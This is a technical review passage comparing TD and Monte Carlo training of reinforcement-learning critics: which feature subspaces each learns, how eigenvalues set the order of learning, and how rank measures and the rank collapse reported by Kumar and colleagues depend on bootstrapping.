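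This limits what we can conclude from the theorem about an ordinary critic with one reward and hundreds of features. TD's stopping conditions leave nearly all of the critic's feature directions undetermined, as regression's do. TD and Monte Carlo regression may still learn different directions, but the difference would come from the different paths they follow to V, not from the final subspace.

With several cumulants, too, the two subspaces must differ only when the features cannot represent every target exactly.

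### Equal expected targets do not imply equal features

In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that TD and Monte Carlo regression estimate the same quantity, so they should differ only in noise. Their argument concerns a network that predicts, from observations of a robot, the probability that the robot will complete its task. Monte Carlo training uses the final outcome as the target at every moment (1 for success, 0 for failure), while TD training uses the predicted probability at the next moment.

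If that next prediction is exact, both targets have the same average, but the TD target is usually less noisy. For example, suppose the chance of success is now 50% and will be either 40% or 60% at the next step, with equal probability. The Monte Carlo target has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the TD target. Wu and colleagues prove that the variance of this ideal TD target is never larger than that of the Monte Carlo target.

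Their proof lets the predictor be any function of the history, subject to a mild technical condition. It works backwards from the outcome, so each TD target is already correct when the predictor uses it. Neither assumption holds for a critic with a single feature in the hall and the room. That critic cannot predict 0 hall visits from the room and 4/3 from the hall while also getting the room visits right, so its errors enter its targets. With the feature (1, 1), TD trains the room's prediction of hall visits towards ½, while Monte Carlo regression trains it towards the true value, 0. This calculation has no sampling noise, so variance cannot explain why the features differ.

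The two results are compatible because they cover different cases. Wu and colleagues' network has a single output that predicts a single final outcome. This is much like the single-reward case, where both methods need only the value function itself. Le Lan and colleagues' theorem is about many predictions that must share a few features.

Wu and colleagues also trained their network both ways and compared its predictions on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The first two measures below show whether predictions rise during an expert's demonstration and fall when the demonstration is played backwards. The others show how well the final prediction matches the outcome of the robot's own attempts.

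| Average over four task suites | TD | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with progress (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Falls in reverse (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Squared error at the end (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Ranks successes above failures (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The large gap in the first two rows shows that targets with the same expected value can lead to quite different predictions when data are limited. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to less noise in the TD targets, which is plausible. But they did not vary the noise separately from the training rule, and they measured outputs, not features.

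### Different cumulants for different methods

Le Lan and colleagues show that when a designer can use only a few auxiliary tasks, which cumulants to choose depends on the training rule. They first train features on the auxiliary tasks, then freeze the features and judge them by how well a new readout learns the value of a randomly drawn reward.

The best cumulants for Monte Carlo regression are the top right singular vectors of S. For the hall and the room, the top vector is proportional to (1, 3.30). Used as a cumulant, it has a value function proportional to (1, 1.87), the same feature that the two indicator cumulants produced together.

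Le Lan and colleagues look for a small set of cumulants from which TD learns the same features as it does from identity cumulants. The set must be an orthonormal basis of the top invariant subspace, so the cumulants must already span the features that TD is meant to learn from them. In the hall and the room, this basis is a constant cumulant, whose value function is also constant.

This recipe assumes that TD learns good features from identity cumulants. Le Lan and colleagues assume this by analogy with the Monte Carlo case, but note that these features are not generally optimal for TD. We can check the assumption for the hall and the room by adding the squared errors for a reward of 1 in the hall to those for a reward of 1 in the room.

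| Single feature | Readout fitted by regression | Readout fitted by TD |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), learned by TD | 1.78 | 2.22 |
| (1, 1.87), learned by Monte Carlo | 1.51 | 1.70 |
| (1, 2.4), best for a TD readout | 1.54 | 1.66 |

Here the Monte Carlo feature is better even when TD fits the final readout. Le Lan and colleagues found the opposite in a four-state room when they made the policy greedier. The left and right singular vectors of S moved apart, and TD's feature began to give a lower error than the Monte Carlo feature under a TD readout.

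Random cumulants require no knowledge of P. Le Lan and colleagues repeated their four-rooms test of them with TD, this time measuring how closely the five features matched the top invariant subspace:

- Standard normal cumulants gave the largest error for every number of tasks.
- Rescaling each normal cumulant to length 1 reduced the error, so the size of the cumulants matters for TD.
- Random 0-or-1 rewards did well for many numbers of tasks, although they had done worst under Monte Carlo regression.
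- Orthogonal cumulants did best once there were enough tasks, as they had under Monte Carlo regression.

The success of orthogonal cumulants fits the theory, since GGᵀ equals the identity when there are as many cumulants as states. The exact differences are harder to trust because the paper gives the number of random seeds as 30 in one place and 3 in another.

In the Four Rooms and Mountain Car experiments, Le Lan and colleagues pre-trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. They used stored data from a random policy, with 40 cumulants in Four Rooms and 80 in Mountain Car. DQN then trained the whole network online on the real reward. Cumulants that reflect the environment's dynamics did best.

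These experiments varied the cumulants but not the training rule, so they do not test whether TD needs different cumulants from Monte Carlo regression. The recipes for the two methods also give almost the same cumulants in Four Rooms, because a random agent's transition matrix there is nearly symmetric. The agent is as likely to make any move as its reverse, except perhaps at the goal.

### Targets that look several steps ahead

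Many agents use n-step targets, which add up n observed rewards before bootstrapping from the critic's own prediction, weighted by γⁿ. One-step TD is the case n = 1, and Monte Carlo regression is the limit of large n.

Le Lan and colleagues extend their analysis to this case in an appendix. Simplifying their formula gives the matrix

SGGᵀSₖᵀ, where Sₖ = I + γP + … + γᵏ⁻¹Pᵏ⁻¹.

When k = 1, Sₖ is the identity and the matrix is the same as for TD learning. As k grows, Sₖ approaches S and the matrix approaches the one for Monte Carlo regression. The feature for the hall and the room changes with the matrix.

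| Steps before bootstrapping | Feature learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1.50) |
| 3 | (1, 1.69) |
| 5 | (1, 1.83) |
| No bootstrapping | (1, 1.87) |

One additional observed reward is enough here for the critic to distinguish the two states because γ is only ½. With γ = 0.99, a 20-step target still weights the bootstrapped prediction by 0.82, so the features could remain much closer to those of one-step TD.

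### From tables to deep networks

Le Lan and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks for future work. Because states share weights in a network, the architecture partly determines which subspaces training can reach. Le Lan and colleagues compared learning speeds in their pre-training experiments, and Wu and colleagues compared predictions. Neither comparison shows how close a deep critic's features come to the predicted subspaces.

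A direct test would need a critic with more independent prediction tasks than features, because otherwise both training rules can converge to the same span. It would also need an environment whose P is known and clearly not symmetric. As the training targets change from one-step to several-step to Monte Carlo, the same network's features should shift gradually from the top eigenvectors of P to the top left singular vectors of S. If the features stayed the same for every target, the architecture or the optimizer would be a more likely explanation than the training rule.

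## The order in which a critic learns its features

Training can stop, or the policy can change, long before a critic's features reach the subspaces that the theorems predict. What the critic has learned by then depends on the order in which TD learning removes its errors. In the simplest case, the eigenvalues of P determine that order.

### Slow and fast distinctions

Consider two rooms with two cells each. At every step, the agent changes rooms with probability 0.05 and is equally likely to land in either cell of the other room. In the left room, it keeps its cell with probability 0.725 and moves to the neighboring cell with probability 0.225. In the right room, each of these probabilities is 0.475. This P is symmetric, with eigenvalues 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the successor matrix has these eigenvalues:

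| Eigenvector over the four cells | What it distinguishes | λ | 1/(1 − γλ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing | 1 | 100 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | the left room from the right room | 0.9 | 9.2 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | the two cells of the left room | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | the two cells of the right room | 0 | 1 |

The last column equals 1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …, the discounted sum of how much of a distinction remains at each step. About 35% of the difference between the rooms remains after ten steps, so the agent's current room affects many future rewards. Only 0.1% of the difference between cells in the left room remains by then.

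Suppose the first cell gives a reward of 1 per step and the others give nothing. The four values are 28.3, 26.3, 22.7 and 22.7. Most of each value is the average of 25, which doesn't help an agent choose between cells. A discount factor near 1 makes this shared part dominate:

| γ | Eigenvalue for the constant direction | Eigenvalue for the rooms | Constant direction's share of the matrix's squared size |
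|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 | 99.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 99.99% |

The constant direction's eigenvalue grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the one for the rooms never exceeds 10.

### Learning rates

Let x = V̂ − V be the vector of prediction errors. Suppose each state has its own adjustable prediction and all states count equally. Small expected TD updates then change V̂ at the rate r + γPV̂ − V̂. Since r = V − γPV, this gives

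dx/dt = −(I − γP)x.

Multiplying an eigenvector by I − γP scales it by 1 − γλ, so the component of the error along that eigenvector shrinks as exp(−(1 − γλ)t). In Monte Carlo regression, the expected target is V, so dx/dt = −x and every component shrinks as exp(−t). With a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is about ten updates of every state.

| Component | Rate | Learned by t = 1 | By t = 10 | By t = 100 |
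|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, TD | 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Rooms, TD | 0.109 | 10% | 66% | 100% |
| Cells of the left room, TD | 0.505 | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| Cells of the right room, TD | 1 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Any component, Monte Carlo | 1 | 63% | 100% | 100% |

TD is slow to correct the constant component because the targets share most of the error. If every prediction is 10 too low, every bootstrapped target is 9.9 too low, which leaves an error signal of only 0.1.

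In the example with a reward in the first cell, a TD critic that starts at zero predicts 4.9, 2.9, 0.9 and 0.9 at t = 10. These predictions are far too low, but they rank the cells correctly, and the difference between the first two is almost exactly right. From a zero start, each component first grows at a speed equal to its size in the reward, so the earliest predictions resemble r. The slow components take longer because their final values are larger relative to this initial speed, not because they start more slowly.

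*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) describes this order in terms of smoothness. It calls a function on states smooth if its value in each state is close to its expected value at the next step. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near 1 is smooth, so TD learns the non-smooth components of V first. Smoothness depends on how the function's value changes over time, so in a video game, a smooth function gives similar values to the last frame of one level and the first frame of the next, even if they look completely different.

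When P is symmetric, the training loss (the squared TD error) is Σ(1 − γλᵢ)²cᵢ², where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of P and cᵢ is the size of the prediction error along the corresponding eigenvector. In the two rooms, an error that is the same in every state adds 1/10,000 as much to the loss as an equally large error in the differences between the right room's cells. A small TD error is therefore weak evidence that a critic's predictions are close to V.

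Multi-step targets reduce these differences. Lyle and Rowland show that n-step targets replace the rate 1 − γλ with 1 − (γλ)ⁿ. With n = 10, the rates in the two rooms become 0.096, 0.685, 0.999 and 1. Only the constant direction is still learned much more slowly than under Monte Carlo regression.

If P is not symmetric, the exponential formula still holds for each coordinate as long as P has a full set of eigenvectors. But these eigenvectors may be far from perpendicular, so errors along different ones can partly cancel or reinforce each other.

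### From predictions to features

Because the constant component decays most slowly, the remaining error V̂ − V eventually points almost exactly in the constant direction. Lyle and Rowland prove this for nearly all starting predictions. They also conclude that, for K separately initialized sets of predictions, the errors come to span the top K eigenvectors. Even without any reward, the predictions take on the shape of the slowest-decaying eigenvectors as they shrink to zero, and these eigenvectors reflect how the agent moves.

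The assumptions rank the eigenvalues by absolute value, but the decay rate depends on their sign as well. An error along an eigenvector with λ = −0.9 disappears faster than one with λ = 0.5. The result therefore holds for the K largest eigenvalues ranked by signed value.

To extend the analysis to features, Lyle and Rowland give the critic M readouts with fixed random weights. The bootstrapped part of the update changes the feature matrix Φ at the rate −(I − γP)ΦWWᵀ, where W contains all the readout weights. With suitable scaling, WWᵀ approaches the identity matrix as M grows, so each feature changes just as a value prediction does in the tabular case. The other assumptions, including a fixed policy, tabular features and real eigenvalues, closely resemble those of Le Lan and colleagues' theorem.

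If there is no reward, the features' span approaches the top K eigenvectors while the features themselves shrink to zero.

When each readout has a random cumulant, the features don't vanish. As described earlier, if the readouts are frozen, the features lean towards the left singular vectors of the successor matrix, and if the readouts adapt fully, they lean towards the top eigenvectors of P. For example, take the agent that leaves the hall with probability ½ and then stays in the room, with γ = ½ and a critic with one feature.

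| | Frozen random readouts | Fully adapted readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Final feature | random, with 76% of its expected squared length along (1, 1.87) | (1, 1) |
| Direction of the last changes to the feature | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The vector (1, 1.87) is the top left singular vector, and (1, 1) is the top eigenvector. In both models, the component along (1, 1) lasts longer than the other component. With frozen readouts, it is the last remaining difference between the feature and its final value, and it shrinks to zero as the feature converges. With adapted readouts, the feature keeps its length as it changes direction, so it ends up lying entirely along (1, 1).

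In the frozen model, each readout's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√M as M grows, so each prediction shrinks towards zero while its cumulant stays the same size. The large-M limit therefore describes only features attached to readouts that have not learned to predict their cumulants.

Lyle and Rowland also simulated a four-room grid in which the readouts learned too. The simulation had ten features, 20 or 200 readouts and no reward. The features first resembled smooth eigenvectors but later converged to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which changes sharply from cell to cell. Lyle and Rowland did not explain this shift. Le Lan and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because, without cumulants, the fully adapted readouts are all zero and the features never move. With a single readout, the features in the simulation hardly changed.

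Extra tasks can contribute only a limited amount early in training. If the frozen readouts predict returns under several discount factors, the features evolve as they would under the average discount factor. For example, predicting with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 has the same effect on the bootstrapped part of the update as using γ = 0.945 alone. Predicting returns under several policies averages the policies in the same way. Lyle and Rowland suggest starting the readouts for different tasks in perpendicular subspaces, which would let each task shape its own features.

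### Networks that share weights

Neural networks usually learn functions that vary smoothly with the input first, which can reverse TD's order. In a simplified model, the errors follow

dx/dt = −K(I − γP)x,

where each entry of the matrix K measures how strongly an update in one state changes the prediction in another. In the two rooms, suppose an update in one cell changes the other cell of the same room by a fraction s as much, and doesn't affect the other room. The rates for the constant and room components are then multiplied by 1 + s, and those for the cells by 1 − s. If s is above about 0.65, the critic learns the difference between the rooms before the difference between the left room's cells. At s = 0.9, the room component has a rate of 0.21, and the two cell components have rates of 0.05 and 0.1.

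Lyle and colleagues suspect that TD harms generalization because its early targets contain little of the smooth components of V, which a network could generalize well. The network therefore spends an important period of training on sharp local differences, which may teach it to treat states separately. In one of their tests, networks interpolated poorly between training states if they had learned rapidly varying functions before learning a value function.

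Update rank is a measure of generalization in larger networks. One optimizer step is tried on each transition in a batch, starting from the same weights every time, and the resulting changes in the predictions for all the batch's states are recorded in a matrix. The network's update rank is the approximate rank of this matrix. A lookup table has full update rank because each step changes only one prediction, while a network with a single parameter has an update rank of one.

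This quantity measures how a critic responds to further training, including changes to its earlier layers. It differs from the effective rank of the features.

DQN agents on Atari started with a low update rank. In games with frequent rewards, the rank rose substantially during training, until the networks' updates resembled those of a lookup table. The rank stayed low in agents that trained without reward. An agent that predicts the whole distribution of returns showed a similar pattern.

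Lyle and colleagues then trained two actor-critic agents on ten levels from each game in ProcGen, a suite of 16 games with automatically generated levels. The agents were PPO, whose actor and critic share layers, and DAAC, which uses separate networks. DAAC's critic, which receives only TD gradients, had the highest update rank early in training in every game, while the actors generally had the lowest.

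The researchers also tried distillation, which trains a new network to copy a finished one. On four Atari games, they trained one set of networks to copy DQN's action values and another to copy its chosen actions. Both kinds of copy changed their actions less often than the original when the researchers added noise to the images or blended two images. The networks that copied actions were more robust than those that copied values, and they matched or nearly matched the original's score on three of the games. On ProcGen, copying PPO's policy clearly improved scores on new levels in five games.

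These results are good evidence that TD-trained networks generalize less between states, but weaker evidence that the order of learning is the cause. Games with frequent rewards differ from reward-free training in the size of the errors as well as their smoothness. Distillation removes bootstrapping but adds a fresh network and fixed targets, and Lyle and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the fixed targets.

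### A network's first informative update

Most of this theory assumes that features either change freely or stay fixed. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, models online TD learning with fixed nonlinear features. Li and colleagues instead follow a finite network through actual gradient steps.

The analysis covers episodes with H stages, in which each observation x is a d-dimensional vector of fixed norm. Each stage has its own critic with one hidden layer of rectifier units. The expected target for action a has the form c + xᵀCx, where the number c and the matrix C depend on the action, so the critic has to learn a quadratic function of x. The hidden units start in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, so the initial predictions are exactly zero but the hidden weights still receive a gradient.

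Li and colleagues prove that one update on an informative target makes the hidden features correlate with the quadratic pattern. They also find that, to leading order, this full update moves the predictions 2(d + 1) times as far towards the quadratic pattern as an update on the same data that changes only the readout. When d = 10, that is 22 times as far. With enough data and hidden units, the full update also gives strictly lower prediction error than the readout-only update.

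The target does not have to be accurate to teach an earlier stage. In a more specialized version of the environment, there are two actions, +1 and −1, and only the last stage gives a reward. The signal travels backwards as follows:

1. In the last stage, the reward depends slightly on the action and on a quadratic function g of the observation. After one update, the critic predicts roughly c + βg for one action and c − βg for the other, with β still too small.
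2. The target for the stage before uses the better action, whose predicted value is c + β|g|. This varies with the observation even though β is wrong.
3. The action in the earlier stage slightly changes which observations come next. The expected target therefore differs between the actions, by an amount that depends on a quadratic function of the earlier observation.

The earlier critic can learn this function and then pass a signal back to the stage before it. Stage h can receive its first signal at update H − h + 1, while the later stages continue to improve.

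The maximum in step 2 is essential because the agent collects its data by acting at random. Under that policy, every action before the last stage has a value of exactly ½, so ordinary policy evaluation would not distinguish between these actions.

The eigenvalue analysis would not predict this backward order. An episode never returns to an earlier stage, so with the terminal state left out, every eigenvalue λ of P is zero and every rate 1 − γλ equals 1. But P lacks a full set of eigenvectors, so the formula for separate components does not apply, and the critic still has to learn later stages before earlier ones.

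Li and colleagues bound the error after K updates by a term that shrinks exponentially with K/(Hd), plus errors from sampling and finite width. The bound excludes any constant that the critic adds to the values of all the actions in a stage, since this doesn't affect which action is best.

The environment is very narrow. Observations are almost uniformly distributed whatever the agent does, the pattern is exactly quadratic, and the stages share no weights. Each update uses a new batch from the random policy, so the learned policy never affects the training data. The signal also becomes tiny in early stages. In the smallest case that the multi-update theorem covers (d = 4 and the simplest transition structure), the best critic's β shrinks at least 96-fold with each earlier stage, and with five stages it is below one billionth in the first. So a bound on the largest error across all stages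 can be small even if the first-stage critic has learned nothing about its actions. The results show that imperfect targets can create useful features, but not how often this happens in ordinary tasks.

### Changing the spectrum by repeating actions

*Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (Azad, Hoffmann et al., 2026) changes the environment's eigenvalues instead of the learning rule. Forward-backward representations use two networks to approximate the successor matrices of many policies. One network encodes the current state and action, the other encodes a future state and action, and the dot product of their outputs estimates the matrix entry for those two state-action pairs. The number of outputs per network limits the rank of the approximation.

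Azad and colleagues have the agent repeat each chosen action k times before choosing again. This roughly raises the eigenvalues to the power k, so small ones shrink almost to zero. For example, if we observe the two-room environment only every ten steps, its eigenvalues become 1, 0.35, 0.001 and 0. Azad and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, with a constant that grows with the number of states and actions.

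The researchers tested the method in three simulated mazes and two object-manipulation tasks. In a continuous four-room maze without repeated actions, raising the number of outputs from 25 to 400 increased the TD error and did not improve the agent's returns. Repeating actions improved returns, and about five to ten repeats worked best. They conclude that larger networks are trained to fit rapidly changing components, which are hard to predict, and that bootstrapping then spreads the errors.

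But repetition can also erase distinctions that the agent needs. In the two rooms, with γ = 0.99 for each original step, observing every tenth step lowers the successor eigenvalue for the rooms from 9.2 to 1.5. Azad and colleagues likewise found that too many repeats lowered returns.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of repetition from that of the discount factor. When Azad and colleagues varied only k, they kept the discount per decision fixed, so more repeats also meant a longer horizon in original steps. The choice of which discount to fix matters in the two rooms, where the constant direction has 99.1% of the successor matrix's squared size without repetition. With ten repeats, that share rises to 99.96% if the discount per decision stays at 0.99, but falls to 96.4% if the discount per original step stays at 0.99. In another experiment, which compared agents with similar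 horizons, combining more repeats with a lower discount per decision also gave higher returns. Repetition can also change how an agent explores, so the eigenvalues may not explain all of the increase in returns.

### Replay data and changing policies

Critics also correct a constant offset slowly outside the tabular case. Adding a constant c to every prediction changes each TD error by −(1 − γ)c, whatever the policy or the mixture of replay data. The same is true with DQN's targets, because adding c to every action value raises the maximum by c. Even if a critic with a target network solves each regression exactly, an offset shrinks only by a factor of γ each time the target network is refreshed. With γ = 0.99, halving the offset takes 69 refreshes.

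Episodes that end are an exception. The target for a final step contains no prediction, so the error there includes the whole offset. A critic may therefore learn the overall level of its predictions quickly when episodes are short.

The order of the other components is less reliable. Even when the critic is a table, it learns each state's value at a speed proportional to how often that state appears in the replay data. If the right room's cells appear a hundred times less often than the left room's, the rate at which the critic learns the difference between the rooms, relative to the left room's updates, falls from 1 to 0.01. Shared weights can also reverse the order, and some combinations of K, P and replay data make TD diverge.

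Changing the policy changes P and its eigenvectors, except the constant one. A critic may therefore never finish learning the slow distinctions of any single policy. The agent can still improve, because choosing actions requires differences between values, and TD learns many of these long before it learns their overall level.

The slow components may also help a critic fit the next policy's value function. When Lyle and Rowland added a policy's own value function to the four features in their chain experiment, the top eigenvectors of P fitted the next policy's value function better than the singular vectors of the successor matrix. Without that addition, the singular vectors had generally done better. TD predictions approach V along these same eigenvectors, so the researchers suggest that TD's path toward V may prepare a critic for the next policy. They computed the features directly from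 P, so the test does not show that a trained network would learn them.

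## Effective rank and implicit under-parameterization

The preceding theorems concern which directions a critic's features span, not how many of those directions a trained network uses appreciably. A last hidden layer with 512 units can span 512 independent directions, but almost all of its output may lie along a few of them. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this happens in deep critics trained by bootstrapping and gets worse with further training. They call it implicit under-parameterization because the network keeps all its parameters but increasingly behaves like a smaller one.

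Their formal definition is narrower and covers any fall in the effective rank of the features that occurs as a by-product of training. Whether the rank falls, and by how much, depends on how we count directions.

### Four ways to count directions

The ordinary rank of Φ, the number of linearly independent columns, is of little use here because even tiny variations count as full directions. Researchers instead use the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure the size of Φ along each singular direction. Four measures are common:

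- The threshold rank is the smallest k for which the k largest singular values make up at least a fraction 1 − δ of the sum of all of them. Kumar and colleagues use δ = 0.01 and write this measure as "srank".
- The entropy-based effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values.
- The stable rank is Σσᵢ² / σ₁².
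- The participation ratio is (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the last three measures equal k, and the threshold rank is k or slightly less. The measures differ when the singular values are unequal. For example, the successor matrix for the two rooms with two cells each has singular values of about 100, 9.2, 2 and 1 when γ = 0.99. The table shows the measures for this matrix, used as a set of features, before and after centring (subtracting each feature's average over the states). The last column is for a matrix with one singular value of 100 and a hundred singular values of 2.

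| Measure | Two rooms | Two rooms, centred | One large value, a hundred small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rank (δ = 0.01) | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 1.52 | 2.04 | 40.7 |
| Participation ratio | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Stable rank | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The last two measures square the singular values, so the largest singular value dominates both measures. In the two rooms, the constant direction accounts for 89% of the sum of the singular values but 99.1% of the sum of their squares. The threshold rank, by contrast, counts nearly every weak direction as a full one in the last column.

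Papers also use the same names for different measures. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) uses "srank" for the stable rank, which is 1.01 in the two rooms, while Kumar and colleagues' srank is 3. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) computes an "effective rank" from the squared singular values of centred features, which gives about 1.3 in the two rooms, compared with 1.52 for the entropy-based formula above. Squaring also narrows the gap to the participation ratio but does not close it. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) includes a proof that, for the same squared values, the participation ratio is never larger than the entropy-based count.

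### A good classifier with a stable rank near 1

In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) trained a convolutional network without skip connections to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. After 300 passes through the data, it classified 90.35% of the test images correctly. The lowest entropy-based effective rank in any layer was 10.4, so every layer had a substantial tail of weaker directions. The lowest stable rank was 1.05, which on its own would suggest that the features had collapsed onto a line. These are minima over all the layers, so they may come from different layers and do not necessarily describe the last hidden layer.

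Changes over time were also hard to interpret. Between the first pass and the last, the effective rank averaged over layers fell from 166 to 33, while the average stable rank rose from 2.2 to 3.0 and accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Effective rank can therefore fall steeply even when a network is learning well.

A high rank did not guarantee success. Of the 192 plain convolutional networks that Gowda and Mittal trained, 18 kept a stable rank above 1.5 at every measurement, and none learned the task. Their gradients had vanished, so training had left their features unchanged and still high-rank. Another 41 networks had both a stable rank of at most 1.05 and an effective rank of at most 1.5, and all 41 performed at chance level. The researchers chose the effective-rank cutoff using these same networks, so this result is not an independent test of the cutoff.

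### Centring, batches and thresholds

Features from rectifier units are never negative, so they usually have a large average, which appears as one dominant singular direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) describes a similar effect in text embeddings, where the mean direction dominates the spectrum unless one centres the data. In the two rooms, centring raises the effective rank from 1.52 to 2.04, even though it removes the constant direction. Centring makes the differences between states clearer, but uncentred features are closer to what the readout receives, and a critic needs them to predict the overall level of the values. Kumar and colleagues' formula does not centre the features.

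The measured rank also depends on the number and mix of states in the batch. The rank of a feature matrix cannot exceed the number of states, so a batch of 32 states has a rank of at most 32. The mix matters even when the features stay the same. If a critic has a separate feature for each of the four cells, it distinguishes them perfectly, and a batch with equal numbers of each cell gives an effective rank of 4. But if a batch of 2,048 states contains the first cell 2,000 times and each of the others 16 times, the singular values are 44.7, 4, 4 and 4, which gives an effective rank of 2.11 and a stable rank of 1.02. The measured rank could fall in this way when an agent improves and starts spending most of its time in one part of the environment.

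Pooling all states can also hide differences between groups of them. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) measured the rank of the matrix that describes how actions respond to observations in policy networks for walking robots. Two network designs had almost the same average rank over all states, 9.77 and 9.85. But when equal numbers of states from two phases of the gait were compared, one design's rank was 1.36 higher while most feet were off the ground than while most were on it. For the other design, the difference was only 0.11.

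The choice of threshold is also arbitrary, so *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) also reports two threshold-free measures. In the two rooms, the threshold rank is 2 for δ = 0.05, 3 for δ = 0.01 and 4 for δ = 0.001. Applying the 99% threshold (δ = 0.01) to squared singular values would reduce the rank from 3 to 1.

These thresholds are relative, so multiplying all the features by the same number doesn't change the rank. An absolute threshold, which counts singular values above a fixed size, gives a lower rank when the features merely shrink. Standard numerical software uses a cutoff that grows with the matrix's size and its largest singular value. *SVD update methods for large matrices and applications* (2018) reports that this cutoff sometimes made the computed rank fall when the matrix was enlarged, which cannot happen to the true rank.

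*No Representation, No Trust* (2024) compares several measures of rank, with relative and absolute thresholds, on agents trained with PPO. The measures gave different values but tended to change in similar ways over time. This supports comparing trends rather than levels, although measures moved in opposite directions in Gowda and Mittal's classifier.

The measured size of a rank collapse also depends on the starting point. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, compared the final rank of critics with their highest rank. In most of the runs used to compare tasks and update rates, the untrained network had the highest rank. A collapse measured this way includes the drop that occurs when a random network first starts to learn, so they also measured the fall from the highest rank after learning had begun.

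### What happened in the original experiments

Kumar and colleagues computed the threshold rank on batches of 2,048 state-action pairs drawn at random from the training data. They first studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset without collecting new experience. The tests covered a 256-cell gridworld, five Atari games and simulated robots from the Gym suite. They used the critic from DQN for Atari and the critic from soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions, for Gym.

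After an initial period of learning, the rank fell in all three settings. On Atari, it often ended between 20 and 100, although the last hidden layer had 512 units. The rank still fell when the researchers increased the Atari datasets from 2.5 million transitions to 10 million. In the gridworld, the rank fell further with 200 gradient steps per round of fitting than with 10.

One possible explanation for the loss of rank is that an offline agent comes to prefer actions that are rare in its data, and its critic then learns from unreliable predictions about them. The researchers tested this with CQL, an offline algorithm that discourages such actions, and found that its critic also lost rank.

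Kumar and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps per environment step in online tests, where agents collect new experience as they learn. DQN normally takes one gradient step for every four environment steps. On Atari, more gradient steps made the rank fall earlier and further. An agent that takes eight times as many gradient steps has also trained for longer, so the researchers plotted the ranks again by number of gradient steps. In four of the five games, the agents that reused their data more still had lower ranks. The pattern also appeared in Rainbow on 16 games, even though Rainbow uses multi-step targets and predicts whole return distributions.

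In the online Gym experiments, however, the rank rose with more gradient steps on three of the four robot tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and fell only on Ant, the most complex. The paper's main text describes the decline as the general pattern, and these exceptions appear in an appendix. The evidence for a decline is therefore strong for offline training and for DQN-style agents on Atari, but mixed for online continuous control.

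The fall in rank can also be temporary. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks the same threshold rank on a simplified version of Breakout. The baseline agent's rank was low for much of training but recovered to near the maximum after about 40 million steps.

### Isolating the effect of bootstrapping

Several parts of Q-learning could lower the rank. The network carries over its weights from earlier rounds, the policy keeps changing, and the targets contain the critic's own predictions. Kumar and colleagues changed these one at a time.

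| Change to training | Where tested | Effect on rank |
|---|---|---|
| Start each round of fitting with a new random network | gridworld | still fell |
| Evaluate a fixed policy with bootstrapped targets | five Atari games | still fell |
| Evaluate a fixed policy with Monte Carlo targets | five Atari games | rose, then levelled off |
| Let the policy change, but use its exact values as targets | gridworld | no significant fall |

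In the first control, each new network can inherit only the previous network's predictions, so damaged weights cannot explain the fall. The second and third rows use the same policy and data and differ only in whether they use bootstrapping.

However, Monte Carlo returns are noisier than bootstrapped targets, and a network may need many directions to fit noise. This could raise the rank without producing better features. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the rank still did not fall in the last control, which used noise-free exact values. But the researchers ran that control only in the gridworld.

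The inputs also mattered. The standard gridworld gave nearby cells similar inputs, but when each cell had its own input unit, the rank ended only about five units below that of a network trained directly on the optimal values. Bootstrapping was necessary for the large drops in rank in these experiments, but its effect also depended on how easily the network could distinguish states. The controls do not identify the mechanism, because bootstrapping changes the targets' size and smoothness as well as their source.

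### The kernel argument

Kumar and colleagues offer two proofs that bootstrapping lowers rank, each for a simplified critic. The first treats the critic as a kernel machine, a model in which a fixed measure of similarity between inputs determines how the fit at one input affects the prediction at another. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this under certain conditions. The argument has six steps:

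1. The policy and the data are fixed. In each round, the critic fits targets y = r + γPQ, where Q is the vector of predictions from the previous round. The first predictions are zero.
2. The critic does not fit the targets exactly. It minimizes the squared error plus c times a penalty on functions that the kernel treats as complex, with c > 0 in every round. The penalty stands in for gradient descent that stops early.
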